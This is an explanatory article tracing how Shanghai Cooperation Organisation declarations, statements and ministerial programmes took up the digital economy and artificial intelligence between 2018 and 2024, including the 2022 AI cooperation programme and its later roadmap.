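# Artificial intelligence and the digital economy in Shanghai Cooperation Organisation summit documents, 2018–2024

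## What the SCO is and how to read its summit documents

The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) is an intergovernmental organisation of Eurasian states. China, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan founded it in Shanghai on 15 June 2001. Its leaders meet once a year and issue a declaration named after the host city, along with separate documents on single subjects. Between 2018 and 2024 they used these texts to set out common positions on the digital economy and, later, on artificial intelligence (AI).

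All the founders except Uzbekistan had belonged to the Shanghai Five, a group that grew out of two agreements, in 1996 and 1997, on military confidence-building and force reductions in their border areas. *What is the SCO?* (SCO, 2023) names terrorism, separatism and extremism in Central Asia as the organisation's first concern. Economic plans followed quickly, and in September 2003 the members signed a 20-year trade and economic programme with a free trade zone as its long-term goal. The founding treaty, the SCO's *Charter of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* of June 2002, lists trade, communication infrastructure, and science and technology among the areas of cooperation. The list does not include digital policy as such, but Article 3 allows the members to add areas by mutual agreement.

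India and Pakistan joined in June 2017, a year before the Qingdao summit. Iran followed on 4 July 2023 and Belarus on 4 July 2024, according to India's Ministry of External Affairs' *Brief on India-SCO Cooperation* (2025). Membership therefore stayed at eight from Qingdao to Samarkand in 2022, then rose to nine at the New Delhi summit and ten at Astana. According to the SCO (2017, since updated), the ten members have over 3.4 billion people and produce about a quarter of world output.

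### Who decides what

The Council of Heads of State, the highest body, sets priorities and decides fundamental questions at the annual summit. The host country holds the chairmanship. The Council of Heads of Government, where the prime ministers meet, approves the budget and deals mainly with economic cooperation. Below them, ministers for particular fields hold their own meetings and can set up expert groups. For example, the ministers responsible for information and communication technologies (ICT) met in Almaty on 1 February 2024 (Government of Kazakhstan, *Digital Forum of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO) Takes Place in Kazakhstan*, 2024).

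Most of the drafting happens before the leaders arrive. National coordinators, one from each member, meet at least three times a year to prepare the councils' sessions, and the foreign ministers go through the draft summit documents about a month ahead. The leaders also delegate work to lower bodies. In *The Samarkand Declaration of the Heads of State Council* (2022), they instructed the prime ministers to improve cooperation on internet commerce through the trade ministers' meeting and a working group. A digital initiative may therefore appear in other documents as well, often before it appears in a summit declaration.

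### Consensus, opt-outs and legal force

Under Article 16 of the Charter, SCO bodies adopt decisions without a vote, provided no member objects while the decision is being considered. The exceptions are suspension and expulsion, which the member concerned cannot veto. A member that accepts a decision but disagrees with part of it may have its opinion recorded. According to the French translation in the United Nations Treaty Series, the opinion is recorded in the minutes of the meeting, so a member can have a reservation that does not appear in the published declaration.

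Article 16 also lets members with no interest in "particular cooperation projects" stay out of them. The others may go ahead, and those that stayed out may join later. This exempts them from the projects but not from the decision itself, which still passes only if no member objects. In practice, a government can agree to a programme and then take no part in the work under it.

Enforcement is light. Members carry out decisions through their own national procedures (Article 17), and SCO bodies check compliance within their competence. The heads of state can suspend a member that systematically fails to meet its obligations, but the Charter creates no court, and members handle disputes over its meaning through consultation. Programmes do not come with their own money, because the common budget funds the permanent bodies, which are the Secretariat in Beijing and the Regional Anti-Terrorist Structure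 in Tashkent. The leaders have long discussed a development bank and a development fund, and in the 2020, 2021 and 2022 declarations they agreed to keep consulting about them.

The members have been open about wanting it this way. In paragraph 11 of the SCO's *Dushanbe Declaration on the Twentieth Anniversary of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation* (2021), they called for deeper cooperation but ruled out both a military alliance and an economic union with "supranational governance institutions". A sentence about AI in an SCO declaration is therefore a different kind of thing from the European Union's AI Act, which applies directly as law in the Union's member states. (The leaders approved a protocol amending the Charter at Bishkek in 2026, according to the SCO's *The Council of Heads of State* (2022, since updated). The summits of 2018 to 2024 came before it.)

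### Declarations, statements, concepts, programmes and plans

The leaders approved 25 documents at Astana in 2024, according to the SCO (2024), and 44 at Samarkand, which the President of Uzbekistan (2022) called a record. The Charter does not define or rank declarations, concepts and programmes, so a reader has to work out their weight from how the members use them.

The 2021 Dushanbe summit produced a fairly typical set of documents. *As a result of the SCO summit, 30 documents were signed* (2021), from the Tajik news agency Asia-Plus, lists one declaration, 22 formal decisions, two statements, two agreements and three other documents. Seven of the decisions approved a programme, a plan or a concept. These programmes, plans and concepts get their standing from the decisions that approve them, and the same rules on consensus and national implementation apply to them.

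A declaration covers all of the SCO's business. The Dushanbe declaration has more than 130 paragraphs in its numbered English translation, and one section covers both nuclear non-proliferation and military band festivals. Most of its sentences express a view or an intention, and very few contain a task with a date. A statement expresses views and intentions on a single subject. The leaders' statement on science, technology and innovation from the same summit (SCO, 2021) has a short preamble followed by eight areas in which the members are determined to "intensify interaction".

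A concept sets out the aims and fields of intended cooperation and leaves the details for later. The members adopted one on digitalisation and ICT in Bishkek in June 2019. In November 2020 the leaders were still calling for an action plan to implement it, and they did not record the plan's adoption until the Samarkand Declaration of September 2022. Programmes are more concrete and often cover fixed years, as the 2022–2024 programme against terrorism did. An action plan is normally the most specific of these documents and lists measures to carry out a concept or programme over a set period, but it may be advisory. For example, the 2021 plan on the economic effects of the pandemic is called a plan of "Joint Measures" in Asia-Plus' list but a plan of "Joint Recommendatory Measures" in the Samarkand Declaration.

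Agreements between governments are treaties, but SCO texts do not always distinguish them clearly from political commitments. In one sentence of the 2021 science statement, for example, the leaders promised to implement a 2013 intergovernmental agreement, a 2016 programme, a 2018 action plan, the 2019 digitalisation concept and their own 2020 statement on the digital economy. Only the 2013 agreement is a treaty. The others are political commitments of varying precision, which each member carries out as far as its own law and budget allow.

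### Where disagreement shows

Every member has to accept a summit declaration, so the text cannot state disagreements openly, but its wording often shows where they are. The clearest example is the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of transport and other infrastructure projects abroad. Most paragraphs of the Dushanbe Declaration have "the Member States" as their subject, but in paragraph 79 Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan reaffirm their support for the initiative. The only members not named are China, which sponsors it, and India. The declarations of 2020 and 2022 name the same six countries.

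The SCO's Moscow Declaration (2020) similarly attributes a position on international information security, a subject closer to AI, to seven named states, including China but again not India. (The SCO's use of this term covers harmful content as well as attacks on networks.) The leaders set out that position in a separate statement whose title names the whole Council of Heads of State, so anyone working from a list of titles would count India as a supporter.

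The phrase "interested member states" is less informative. At Samarkand, the interested members adopted a roadmap for using national currencies in trade, a framework on trade in services, a plan for trade within the region and a statement on supply chains. The wording implies that at least one government stayed out, but the declaration does not list the participants. The absence of such markers is weaker evidence than their presence, because members can record reservations in the minutes.

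### "Noted", "welcomed", "adopted"

Kazakhstan's plan for a pool of technology parks shows how an idea moves slowly through these documents. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev proposed it at the Bishkek summit in June 2019 to help the members' technology parks work together. The leaders "noted" the initiative in the Moscow Declaration of November 2020.

Noting an initiative commits no member to anything. It means that a government made a proposal and no other member blocked its mention. The leaders noted more than a dozen initiatives in the same declaration, with very different results. Uzbekistan's "Green Belt" environmental programme won approval at the next summit. Tajikistan had asked for regular meetings of energy ministers and of industry ministers, and the members decided in 2021 to establish both. Russia's idea of a Greater Eurasian Partnership was still only "noted" in 2021 and 2022.

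Early in 2021, experts reviewed Kazakhstan's draft concept for the technology parks article by article and agreed to send comments on the "reserved provisions", the points still open, by 19 March (SCO, 2021). They had not finished when they met again in April, and the SCO (2021) announced another round for May. At the September summit, the leaders said in their science statement that they "welcome" the initiative. "Welcome" expresses approval, unlike "noted", but there was still no agreed document. The prime ministers approved the concept on 25 November 2021.

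Approval produced an agreed text, and in the Samarkand Declaration the leaders stressed the need to implement the concept. But the commission that was to manage the pool did not meet until 1 February 2024, in Almaty, more than four and a half years after Tokayev's speech. According to the SCO (2024), the participants exchanged views on start-ups and training and signed a protocol. Its account mentions no joint project or budget. In May 2026 a deputy mayor of Almaty, Olzhas Smagulov, proposed a permanent platform for cooperation between SCO technology parks, innovation centres and start-up networks, according to Akchabar's *Almaty proposes that SCO member states establish a platform for cooperation* (2026). Smagulov may have meant something broader than the pool, but his proposal suggests that the pool had not yet become the working link that Tokayev wanted.

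When leaders "note the adoption" of a programme, they are acknowledging a step that may have happened elsewhere, for instance among ministers or only among the interested members. The phrase is good evidence that the programme exists, but not that the heads of state adopted it themselves.

### Reading in translation

Russian and Chinese are the SCO's only official languages. The English versions are translations, and they sometimes differ. The Dushanbe Declaration has at least two English versions. The one from India's foreign ministry has the paragraph numbers used above, and the one from the Secretariat is unnumbered. In the Indian version, the members want their authorities to "work together" on digital literacy. In the Secretariat's version (SCO, 2021), they support "regulating cooperation" between government bodies in that field, which readers could easily mistake for a plan to introduce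 regulation.

This matters for AI because searching only the English texts for "artificial intelligence" can miss references and invite false ones. The English Samarkand Declaration mentions a concept for cooperation in "intellectual agriculture", which a reader might mistake for an early reference to AI. The SCO's Russian text has «умного» сельского хозяйства, "smart" agriculture, and the Chinese text, the SCO's *上海合作组织成员国元首理事会撒马尔罕宣言* (2022), has the equivalent 智慧农业. The English text of the Moscow Declaration, two years earlier, also uses "smart agriculture", in noting Uzbekistan's proposal for a concept on it and agricultural innovation. The Chinese term for artificial intelligence, 人工智能, does not occur in the Chinese Samarkand text, which is worth checking because members approved a cooperation programme on AI in the same year. A sound search has to cover 人工智能 and the Russian искусственный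 интеллект for every summit, as well as the English phrase.

Translation also alters small words that determine how much weight a passage carries. The English Samarkand text refers to "interested" member states in some places and "stakeholder" member states in another, while the Russian uses заинтересованные throughout. In English, the interested members "endorse" the framework on trade in services, but in Russian they approved it (утвердили). Even the texts in the two official languages, Russian and Chinese, differ. On the Belt and Road, the six named states "note" the ongoing joint work in Russian and "support" it in Chinese. In the Russian text, the members noted the adoption of a digital literacy programme, whereas in the Chinese text they adopted it.

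## Qingdao 2018 to Dushanbe 2021: the digital economy enters the declarations

AI had appeared in an SCO summit document by November 2020 at the latest, when the leaders listed it among subjects for joint study in a statement on the digital economy adopted alongside the Moscow Declaration. That was two years before the members approved a cooperation programme on AI, and nearly four years before AI first appeared in a summit declaration, at Astana. The English texts of the four declarations from Qingdao in 2018 to Dushanbe in 2021 do not mention AI, but their coverage of the digital economy grew from part of a sentence to a subsection with its own heading.

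### Qingdao 2018

At Qingdao, the leaders' statements on digital technology mostly concerned security and internet governance. In the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO)'s *Qingdao Declaration of the Council of Heads of State* (2018), they called for universal rules on state behaviour in the "information space". They wanted a United Nations (UN) working mechanism, with fair representation of the world's regions, to draft the rules and a General Assembly resolution to formalise them. They also wanted every state to have an equal part in governing the internet, and a "more representative and democratic" international body to manage its key resources. For their own practical cooperation, they relied on an agreement on international information security that SCO governments had signed in Yekaterinburg in 2009.

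The economic part has one sentence on the digital economy, recognisable as such only in Chinese. The leaders stressed the value of exchanging knowledge and good practice in ICT, "including digital technology" in the SCO's English text but 包括数字经济在内 ("including the digital economy") in the Chinese. Someone reading only the English would conclude that the phrase first appeared a year later, at Bishkek.

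E-commerce came up separately, alongside services and small businesses, as a source of growth and jobs, and the leaders wanted to develop the legal basis for all three. On innovation, they thought it important to coordinate their policies on technology platforms, innovation clusters and high-tech companies, and to run joint projects. AI is not on that list in either the English or the Chinese text, though it would have fitted there. It is also missing from the closing part, which covers culture, education, joint research and health (Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, 2018).

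The leaders attached no document on the digital economy. The texts the SCO listed after the summit cover trade procedures, epidemics, tourism and small business, among other subjects. China held the chairmanship and could have proposed a document on the digital economy, but Xi Jinping's speech gives no sign that it wanted to. In *Full text of President Xi's speech at SCO Summit*, Xi (2018) announced a 30 billion yuan lending facility and offered to train 2,000 law enforcement officers and provide services from China's weather satellites. He mentioned information security once and did not mention the digital economy or AI.

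### Bishkek 2019

A year later, the Bishkek Declaration (Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, 2019) gave the digital economy more prominence. In it, the leaders recognised "innovation and the digital economy as a key factor" for medium- and long-term growth. They also said they were ready to harmonise their innovation policies, a more ambitious term than the "coordinating" of Qingdao, but set out no measures for doing so.

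This time the declaration drew on a separate document, the Concept of Cooperation in digitalisation and ICT, which the members adopted on the day of the summit, 14 June 2019. The leaders presented it as the basis for joint programmes, research, exchanges between scholars and "special competitions" within the SCO. They did not single out any technologies.

E-commerce had made less progress. The leaders agreed to examine the prospects for cooperation and to keep working on draft documents. They also supported technology parks and business incubators, partly to help young people start companies. The English text does not mention AI.

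The "key factor" formula stayed in the declarations after it stopped referring to the digital economy. In the Moscow Declaration the key factor was innovation in science and technology, and at Dushanbe it was simply innovation. The digital economy had probably not become less important, because by then it had a statement of its own.

### Moscow 2020: AI in a separate statement

Russia chaired the next summit, which was held online on 10 November 2020 because of the pandemic. The leaders adopted six statements in addition to the declaration, including one on cooperation in the digital economy. Uzbekistan initiated that statement, according to the office of its president, Shavkat Mirziyoyev. In his speech to the other leaders, Mirziyoyev called the statement timely and proposed a programme on digital literacy.

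Vladimir Norov, the SCO's secretary-general, went through the new documents at a press conference six days later, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (2020) published his remarks. By his account, the leaders described digital technologies as one of the key factors in speeding up economic development and making industries more competitive. They opposed measures that hinder international cooperation on the digital economy, and they set out three areas for their own work:

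- developing cooperation on digitalisation and ICT in industry, transport, agriculture, health care, education, trade, finance and several other sectors;
- considering projects on new models of digital business, including for small companies, and on training specialists;
- studying further cooperation on AI, robotics and the Internet of Things (everyday and industrial devices connected to networks), along with innovation clusters, start-ups and the use of ICT in public services.

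AI is in the last group, which has the weakest wording. The members agreed to study whether and how they might cooperate on it, and Norov's summary of the item doesn't define AI or mention a project or date.

Norov was summarising, so his wording may not match the statement's exactly. But he headed the SCO's Secretariat and was going through the summit's documents one by one, so he is unlikely to have added AI to the list himself. The press focused on other passages. CGTN's *SCO nations to speed up digital economy to fend off pandemic impact* quotes the leaders on digital transformation, connectivity and exchanging experience under UN leadership. Zhang (2020), in *SCO secretary-general calls for closer cooperation on digital economy*, highlights a passage on the members' technological competitiveness. Neither report mentions AI in the statement.

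It is less clear who wanted AI in the text. China is an obvious candidate. In his summit speech, *Carrying Forward the Shanghai Spirit and Deepening Solidarity and Collaboration*, Xi called on members to "step up cooperation in digital economy, e-commerce, artificial intelligence and smart cities", and said that China would host a forum on the digital economy industry in Chongqing in 2021. This was a marked change from his Qingdao speech. In Norov's list of the leaders' proposals, only Xi's include AI. However, officials normally settle such texts before the leaders meet, so the speech cannot have been the source of the wording. The statement was also Uzbekistan's initiative. China may have asked for the item during the drafting, or Uzbekistan or Russia may have put it in.

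### What the Moscow Declaration left out

The English text of the SCO's Moscow Declaration does not mention AI. In it, the leaders favoured sharing good practice on the digital economy and "upholding the principles of fair competition when developing digital technology", and left other digital matters, including AI, to the separate statement. A reader who searched only the main declarations could therefore conclude that the SCO first addressed AI in 2022.

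They did not define fair competition. The phrase could mean restraining dominant companies or keeping markets open to foreign suppliers. Xi's speech fits the second meaning better, since he asked for an "open, fair and nondiscriminatory business environment" for the members' companies in each other's countries. That does not prove China supplied the phrase.

China had also proposed closer cooperation in high technology and more industrial use of advanced technical solutions. The leaders noted this initiative and added that the members' ministries and agencies should examine it, but they did not approve it or set a deadline for examining it. This response went slightly further than their response to Uzbekistan's proposal for regular contact between the heads of information technology agencies, or to India's for a working group on innovation and start-ups. The declaration did not mention China's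 Global Initiative on Data Security, although Xi had invited the other members to take part in it.

Two more documents from the summit touch on digital policy. The Astana Times' *SCO Leaders Sign Moscow Declaration, Consolidate Efforts to Overcome COVID-19 Consequences* lists a concept for developing remote and rural areas "in the Digital Age", as well as an action plan for 2021–2025 with nearly 150 practical measures. Norov included digital technologies among the plan's economic priorities.

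India did not join the leaders' statement on international information security. According to Norov, the statement deals with UN rules for state behaviour, binding international instruments against "information crime" and cooperation against terrorist use of ICT. Its supporters also wanted equal and non-discriminatory conditions for business in new technologies, and wanted international bodies to agree on technical standards for information security.

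The declaration gives no reason for India's absence. India probably objected to something in the 2020 statement, or to the statement as a whole, rather than to all cooperation in the field. The rest of the same paragraph, including the call for UN rules, refers to "the member states" without exception, as does the next paragraph, on drawing up an SCO plan for information security. At Dushanbe the following year, the leaders referred to a plan for 2022–2023 as a basis for the members' joint work and did not list any countries.

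### Dushanbe 2021

The SCO's Dushanbe Declaration has a subsection called "Digitalization and Development of Innovation" (paragraphs 120 to 122 of the numbered English version). None of the three earlier declarations had a heading for the subject. But Dushanbe's has headings for nearly everything, including sport and tourism, so the heading alone is weak evidence of a higher priority.

In the first of the three short paragraphs, the leaders repeat the formula about innovation and growth. In the second, they call for closer cooperation on the digital economy, attention to the effects of the digital divide between members, and an end to discriminatory measures. The third covers knowledge sharing and joint research in digitalisation, innovation and ICT. The leaders do not set dates or name projects.

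At Dushanbe the leaders used the term "digital divide" three times, in paragraph 50 on digital literacy, paragraph 82 on sharing experience of national digital economy plans, and paragraph 121. The term does not appear in the English declarations of 2018, 2019 or 2020, in which the leaders wrote about the digital economy mostly as a source of growth. At Dushanbe they also acknowledged that some members were behind others, which gives the less advanced members a reason to want joint programmes.

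Elsewhere in the text, the leaders also referred to the digitalisation of agriculture, digital technology on transport routes, electronic exchange of customs information and telemedicine. Some of these topics had appeared earlier, such as telemedicine at Bishkek, but the range was now wider.

China's high-technology proposal from the previous year seems to have entered the common text. In paragraph 104, on industry, the members see a need for closer cooperation in high technology and for the "introduction of technological achievements into production". This is very close to what the leaders had asked the ministries to examine ten months earlier, but the members no longer attribute it to China. If it is the same idea, it went from "noted" to agreed language much faster than Kazakhstan's technology parks did. It was also easier to accept, because it required no new body.

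Funding for joint scientific projects remained a difficulty. In paragraph 130, the leaders said only that they would consider, among other things, "the possibility of creating" a mechanism to provide it.

The English text of the declaration does not mention AI, and neither does the leaders' separate statement on science, technology and innovation. But in that statement the leaders promised to implement their 2020 statement on the digital economy, so the undertaking to study cooperation on AI was still in force when the members turned to a programme the next year.

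### Opposition to "discriminatory measures"

One sentence recurs with small changes in the Bishkek, Moscow and Dushanbe declarations. At Bishkek the leaders opposed "discriminatory measures imposed under any pretext" that impede the digital economy and communications technology. At Moscow they opposed discriminatory "steps" that "can impede" the same things. Read literally, the Moscow wording would cover a measure before it had done any harm, but the English texts come from different translators, so the difference may mean nothing.

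In the Bishkek and Moscow declarations, the sentence appears in the security part, next to the call for rules on how states behave in the information space. At Dushanbe the leaders used it twice, in paragraph 45 on information security and again in paragraph 121 on digitalisation, as part of economic policy.

The leaders never specified which measures they meant, or whose. The phrase "under any pretext" suggests that other governments were giving reasons the leaders did not accept, and its place beside information security suggests that those reasons concerned security. Norov's summary of the 2020 information security statement supports this reading, since it refers to a balance between "security and development", non-discriminatory conditions for technology businesses and internationally agreed standards. The complaint therefore seems to be about governments excluding foreign technology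 suppliers on security grounds. Restrictions on Chinese companies would fit, but the declarations do not name a company or a country, so the connection is an inference from the wording.

India accepted the sentence, even though it did not join the 2020 information security statement. Each time, the sentence speaks for the member states as a whole. In *Letter dated 5 July 2019 from the Permanent Representative*, Russia's ambassador to the UN, Nebenzia (2019), forwarded the Bishkek Declaration on behalf of all eight members, listing India by name, and asked for it to circulate as a General Assembly document. The principle evidently suited every member. It is vague enough for any of them to cite against a restriction it dislikes, possibly one imposed by another member. The sentence seems to drop out of the declarations after Dushanbe.

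### The national segment of the internet

In paragraph 51 of the Dushanbe Declaration, the leaders held that every country should have the same right to regulate the internet, and that each state has a "sovereign right" to run its own "national segment". The English declarations of Bishkek and Moscow have no equivalent. The nearest earlier text is the internet governance paragraph from Qingdao in 2018, in which the leaders wanted equal participation in running the internet as a whole and a more representative body in charge of its key resources. In 2021 they kept the idea of equality but applied it to each state's right to regulate, and they dropped the international body.

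The national segment clause extends to the internet generally the leading role that the leaders had earlier claimed for states in fighting extremism. At Moscow they had insisted on the "leading role of the concerned states and their agencies" in dealing with extremist content online. At Dushanbe, four paragraphs before the clause, they called for an information space based on state sovereignty and non-interference in internal affairs. They did not say whether a particular event or dispute had prompted the clause.

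Under the clause, each government manages its own segment of the internet, so common rules on online services or data depend on what each chooses to adopt at home. The clause can also conflict with the opposition to discriminatory measures. A government that blocks a foreign service can describe this as managing its national segment, while the service's home country can call it discrimination under a pretext. The leaders put both principles in the same subsection at Dushanbe and did not say which should prevail. The right to manage a national segment stayed in the declarations through Astana in 2024.

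## Samarkand 2022: an AI programme and the ministers' work around it

Less than two years after the leaders agreed to study cooperation on AI, eight ministries from their governments signed a programme for it on 16 September 2022, during the Samarkand summit. The President of Uzbekistan (2022) included the programme in the official list of summit documents, and the state news agency published a matching list, UzA's *Documents signed following the Samarkand Summit* (2022). However, the English text of the leaders' Samarkand Declaration does not mention the programme or AI.

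The official list partly explains this. It separates the heads of state's own decisions and statements from documents signed "as a part of the event", and the AI programme is in the second group, so strictly speaking the leaders did not approve it themselves. But their declaration mentions many other documents from that group, including a renewable energy programme, a telemedicine concept and a memorandum on museums.

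They also left out the action plan for scientific and technical cooperation in 2022–2025. Their short passage on science referred only to their own 2021 statement. Most likely, the passage was not updated to include the new science documents. Reluctance about AI seems a less likely reason, because ministries from all eight members signed the programme the same day.

### What the leaders said about digital policy

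The internet policy observatory Digital Watch counted digital topics in 16 of the declaration's 120 points and found that security issues dominated the text (*Digital topics in Samarkand Declaration*). Five of these points are consecutive, appearing as paragraphs 23 to 27 in a numbered translation of the SCO's *Samarkand Declaration of the Council of Heads of State* (2022). They cover information security, digital literacy, threats in the information space, national segments of the internet, and the "militarization" of ICT.

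The economic passages are short and do not mention AI, though it would have fitted easily into any of them. The leaders promised to keep cooperating on the digital economy and noted the results of the first meeting of ICT ministers, held in Tashkent in November 2021. They wanted to strengthen technology parks, conduct joint research and development, and start new digital projects. They also decided to set up a working group on start-ups and innovation.

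The leaders saw a need for joint efforts to digitise health care and mentioned the new concept for cooperation in telemedicine (treating or advising patients remotely). They discussed digital literacy twice, once among the security paragraphs as a way to bridge the digital divide and again under education. At Dushanbe they had written about a digital divide between members. In the opening of the Samarkand text, they described a growing "technological and digital gap" (the SCO's English version) as one cause of instability in the world economy.

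### What is in the AI programme

The SCO has published the programme in Russian. Its full title describes cooperation "between the authorised bodies" of the member states, whereas the Uzbek list calls it a programme of the member states. The full title is more precise, because the parties are ministries. India, China and Pakistan signed through their science and technology ministries; Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan through their ministries of education and science; Russia through its Ministry of Science and Higher Education; and Uzbekistan through its Ministry of Innovative Development. India joined this programme, although it had stayed out of the 2020 statement on information security.

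The ministries' stated aim is to develop cooperation on AI research and on the wide use of AI. They expect this to raise living standards, stimulate the economy, ensure regional and national security and help maintain law and order. They then list eleven fields of cooperation, which fall roughly into four groups:

- **Research and training:** exchanging experience, joint research (including on algorithms and mathematical methods), professional training, and conferences and student competitions.
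- **Business:** joint start-ups and accelerators, investment in research, public-private partnerships, and joint production of software, technology and services by the members that want it.
- **Data and hardware:** technology for collecting and storing the data used to train and test AI, and better access to hardware and good-quality data.
- **Rules:** exchanging experience in drawing up legal and ethical rules for interaction between people and AI.

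Security and law enforcement are among the aims, but none of the eleven fields deals with them. Under the field on rules, the ministries would exchange experience of making rules but would not write any together. The stated purpose is to stimulate the development and use of AI. The ministries' principles include human rights, transparency and security, but none of the fields covers testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour or preventing their misuse.

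The programme has no budget, end date or named project. Members that want a joint project have to agree on it separately. The SCO's standing working group on scientific and technical cooperation coordinates the work with the science ministers' meeting and the Secretariat. The ministries told the working group to draft a roadmap of "specific practical measures" but set no deadline.

Under the final clauses, the programme runs from the day of signature "in accordance with" the roadmap, which the working group had not yet written. From September 2022 the members therefore had an AI programme in force without the roadmap that was supposed to set out their work.

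### Uzbekistan's part, and the question of who proposed it

Uzbekistan held the chairmanship in 2021–2022, which makes it a plausible source of the AI programme. Its role in other Samarkand documents is well recorded. Mirziyoyev (2020), in *President Shavkat Mirziyoyev’s speech at the SCO videoconference summit*, asked for a digital literacy programme, a telemedicine concept and a programme to encourage industrial cooperation between businesses. All three were among the Samarkand documents. He also asked for meetings of the agencies responsible for reducing poverty and for an international forum on the subject in Uzbekistan, and both took place there in the first half of 2022.

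AI was not among his proposals in that speech. Obid Khakimov, the director of a research centre under the Uzbek president's administration, later discussed the chairmanship in *Samarkand Spirit* (2022), an article on a United Nations website. He wrote that Mirziyoyev initiated 14 of the documents that the members developed during the chairmanship. Khakimov lists the transport concept and the infrastructure programme among his examples, but he does not mention AI.

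Chinese leaders had raised the subject earlier. At the prime ministers' meeting in Tashkent in November 2019, Premier Li Keqiang urged the members to promote digitalisation and AI to upgrade their economies, according to CGTN (2019). At the 2020 summit, Xi called for cooperation on AI. These statements show China's interest in the subject but not that it proposed the programme. The ministries do not name an initiator in the text. In the preamble they cite the leaders' 2020 statement on the digital economy, so the proposal may have come out of routine work among officials.

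### The digital literacy programme

Mirziyoyev's digital literacy proposal took 22 months to become a signed programme. Most signatories were digital or communications ministries, but the foreign ministry signed for China and the ministry of education and science signed for Tajikistan. According to the SCO's Russian text, the signatories wanted to help people use the internet, online services and electronic payments safely and effectively, and to give teachers and students a platform for sharing educational resources.

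Some of the commitments are tentative. For example, the parties agreed to "discuss" standards for digital education and the creation of a shared digital education platform. Others are more direct, such as exchanges of students and specialists, teacher training and joint research.

AI appears three times in the programme. The parties planned to develop teaching materials that use AI, run joint projects to equip schools with AI technology and fast internet, and conduct research and hold conferences on how AI could improve digital literacy. The leaders noted the programme's adoption in the declaration, though without using the term "AI".

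The arrangements for carrying out the digital literacy programme are much like those for the AI programme. Interested members agree on projects and funding case by case, and a working group was to draft an action plan. In November 2022 the prime ministers called for the literacy programme to be implemented, but they did not mention it in their communiqué a year later.

### AI in the prime ministers' communiqués

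The prime ministers had written about AI before Samarkand, though not consistently. The SCO's *Joint Communiqué on the results of the seventeenth meeting of the Council* (2018) covers e-commerce and the need to narrow the technological gap between members, but not AI. On 30 November 2020, the prime ministers stressed the importance of practical projects in science and in "new and advanced technologies, including artificial intelligence" (SCO, 2020). In the same paragraph, they mentioned the science ministers' meeting in Moscow a year earlier.

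The leaders' digital economy statement came 20 days before that communiqué and is the earliest joint SCO text of the period that certainly covers AI. The prime ministers' 2019 communiqué may be an earlier one. The preamble to the AI programme cites it and the 2020 communiqué, which mentions AI, but leaves out the 2021 communiqué, which does not. If the ministries left that one out because it doesn't mention AI, the 2019 communiqué probably does, which would fit with Li's speech at the same meeting. This inference is not certain, because the preamble also cites the Moscow Declaration, whose English text does not mention AI.

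The SCO's *Joint Communique following the 20th Meeting of the Council* (2021) covers digital policy extensively. The prime ministers welcomed the start of regular meetings of ICT ministers, which Uzbekistan had proposed, and called for coordinated efforts to address the digital divide. They also endorsed the results of three meetings that the science and technology working group held that year. This group later received the task of writing the AI roadmap, and it may already have been preparing the programme in 2021.

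On 1 November 2022, six weeks after the Samarkand summit, the prime ministers mentioned the AI programme by name, which the leaders had not done. They said they "consider important the implementation" of both the programme and the science action plan (SCO, 2022). They also repeated the objection to "discriminatory measures under any pretext" in the digital economy. The leaders had dropped that objection from their Samarkand declaration, but the members evidently still held it.

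The prime ministers approved a separate programme on the digital economy the same day. The SCO's Russian text of the programme lists "technological solutions based on artificial intelligence" among the infrastructure that members would help to develop, along with 5G mobile networks, the industrial Internet of Things and smart cities. That day's English communiqué does not mention the programme. This omission supports the simpler reading of the Samarkand Declaration, because it is another case of a meeting's main text leaving out a document that the meeting produced.

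India's foreign minister signed the decision approving the digital economy programme, but the programme names only the other seven members as its parties. India appears to have let the decision pass and stayed out of the work, as the Charter allows. It may have objected to the preamble's favourable mentions of the Greater Eurasian Partnership and of initiatives on "global development", which probably include China's Global Development Initiative. AI is unlikely to have been the obstacle, because India had signed the AI programme in September.

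The SCO's *Joint communique following the 22nd meeting of the Heads of Government* (2023), adopted in Bishkek on 26 October, mentions AI twice. The prime ministers praised an initiative to draft a programme for a "New Economic Dialogue" that would cover robotics, AI, biotechnology and other industries. Uzbekistan had proposed such a dialogue the year before. They also called for implementation of the AI programme, which the English text wrongly dates to September 2023 instead of September 2022.

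The prime ministers next met in Islamabad on 15–16 October 2024, three months after the leaders first put AI in a summit declaration. According to TASS, they described "tectonic shifts in the global economy" and listed AI, digital assets and e-commerce among the fields advancing rapidly. AI appears there as part of the economic background, whereas it had been a subject for cooperation in the texts of 2020, 2022 and 2023.

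### Science ministers and ICT ministers

Before 2024, the prime ministers generally connected AI with science policy. In 2020, 2022 and 2023 they mentioned it next to the results of science ministers' meetings, and in the 2022 communiqué the AI programme comes immediately after the science ministers' meeting held in Tashkent on 8 April 2022. They covered the ICT ministers' meetings separately, and their summaries of the first one, in Tashkent on 25 November 2021, and of an online meeting on 13 May 2023 do not mention AI.

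This division of labour probably also helps explain the silence at Samarkand. When the leaders wrote about the digital economy, they mainly referred to the ICT ministers and their action plan, while other ministries were responsible for the AI programme.

At their fifth meeting, in Bishkek on 27 April 2026, the ICT ministers also discussed introducing ICT and AI in public administration and key sectors of the economy, according to the SCO's *Meeting of Heads of ICT Agencies and the Artificial Intelligence Forum* (2026). The emphasis had moved from research towards use by governments.

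### The roadmap and the Chinese centre

The roadmap is dated 12 June 2025, almost two years and nine months after the ministries signed the programme. In their 2025 Tianjin Declaration, the leaders called for the roadmap to be implemented and gave Chengdu as its place of origin, according to Republic World's *India Pledges Commitment to AI Collaboration At SCO Summit*. The science ministers held their ninth meeting in Chengdu on 12 June, according to China Daily's *SCO ministers reaffirm sci-tech cooperation in Chengdu* (2025), so they almost certainly adopted the roadmap there. By then the science action plan that accompanied the AI programme was in its last year.

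The programme's name varies in translation. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* gives the same place and date but calls it a "Development Plan for Cooperation". The leaders' passage on the roadmap lists none of its measures.

At a forum in Tianjin on 29 May 2025, two weeks before the Chengdu meeting, China invited the other members to help build an AI application centre. The plan covered training, industrial cooperation and open-source services, according to Xinhua's *China invites SCO member states to jointly build AI application center* (2025). By June 2026 a China-SCO centre for AI cooperation, apparently the same one, had a director, Pan Jingyu. Pan met the SCO's secretary-general, Nurlan Yermekbayev, who praised "the decision of the Chinese side" to establish the centre (SCO, 2026).

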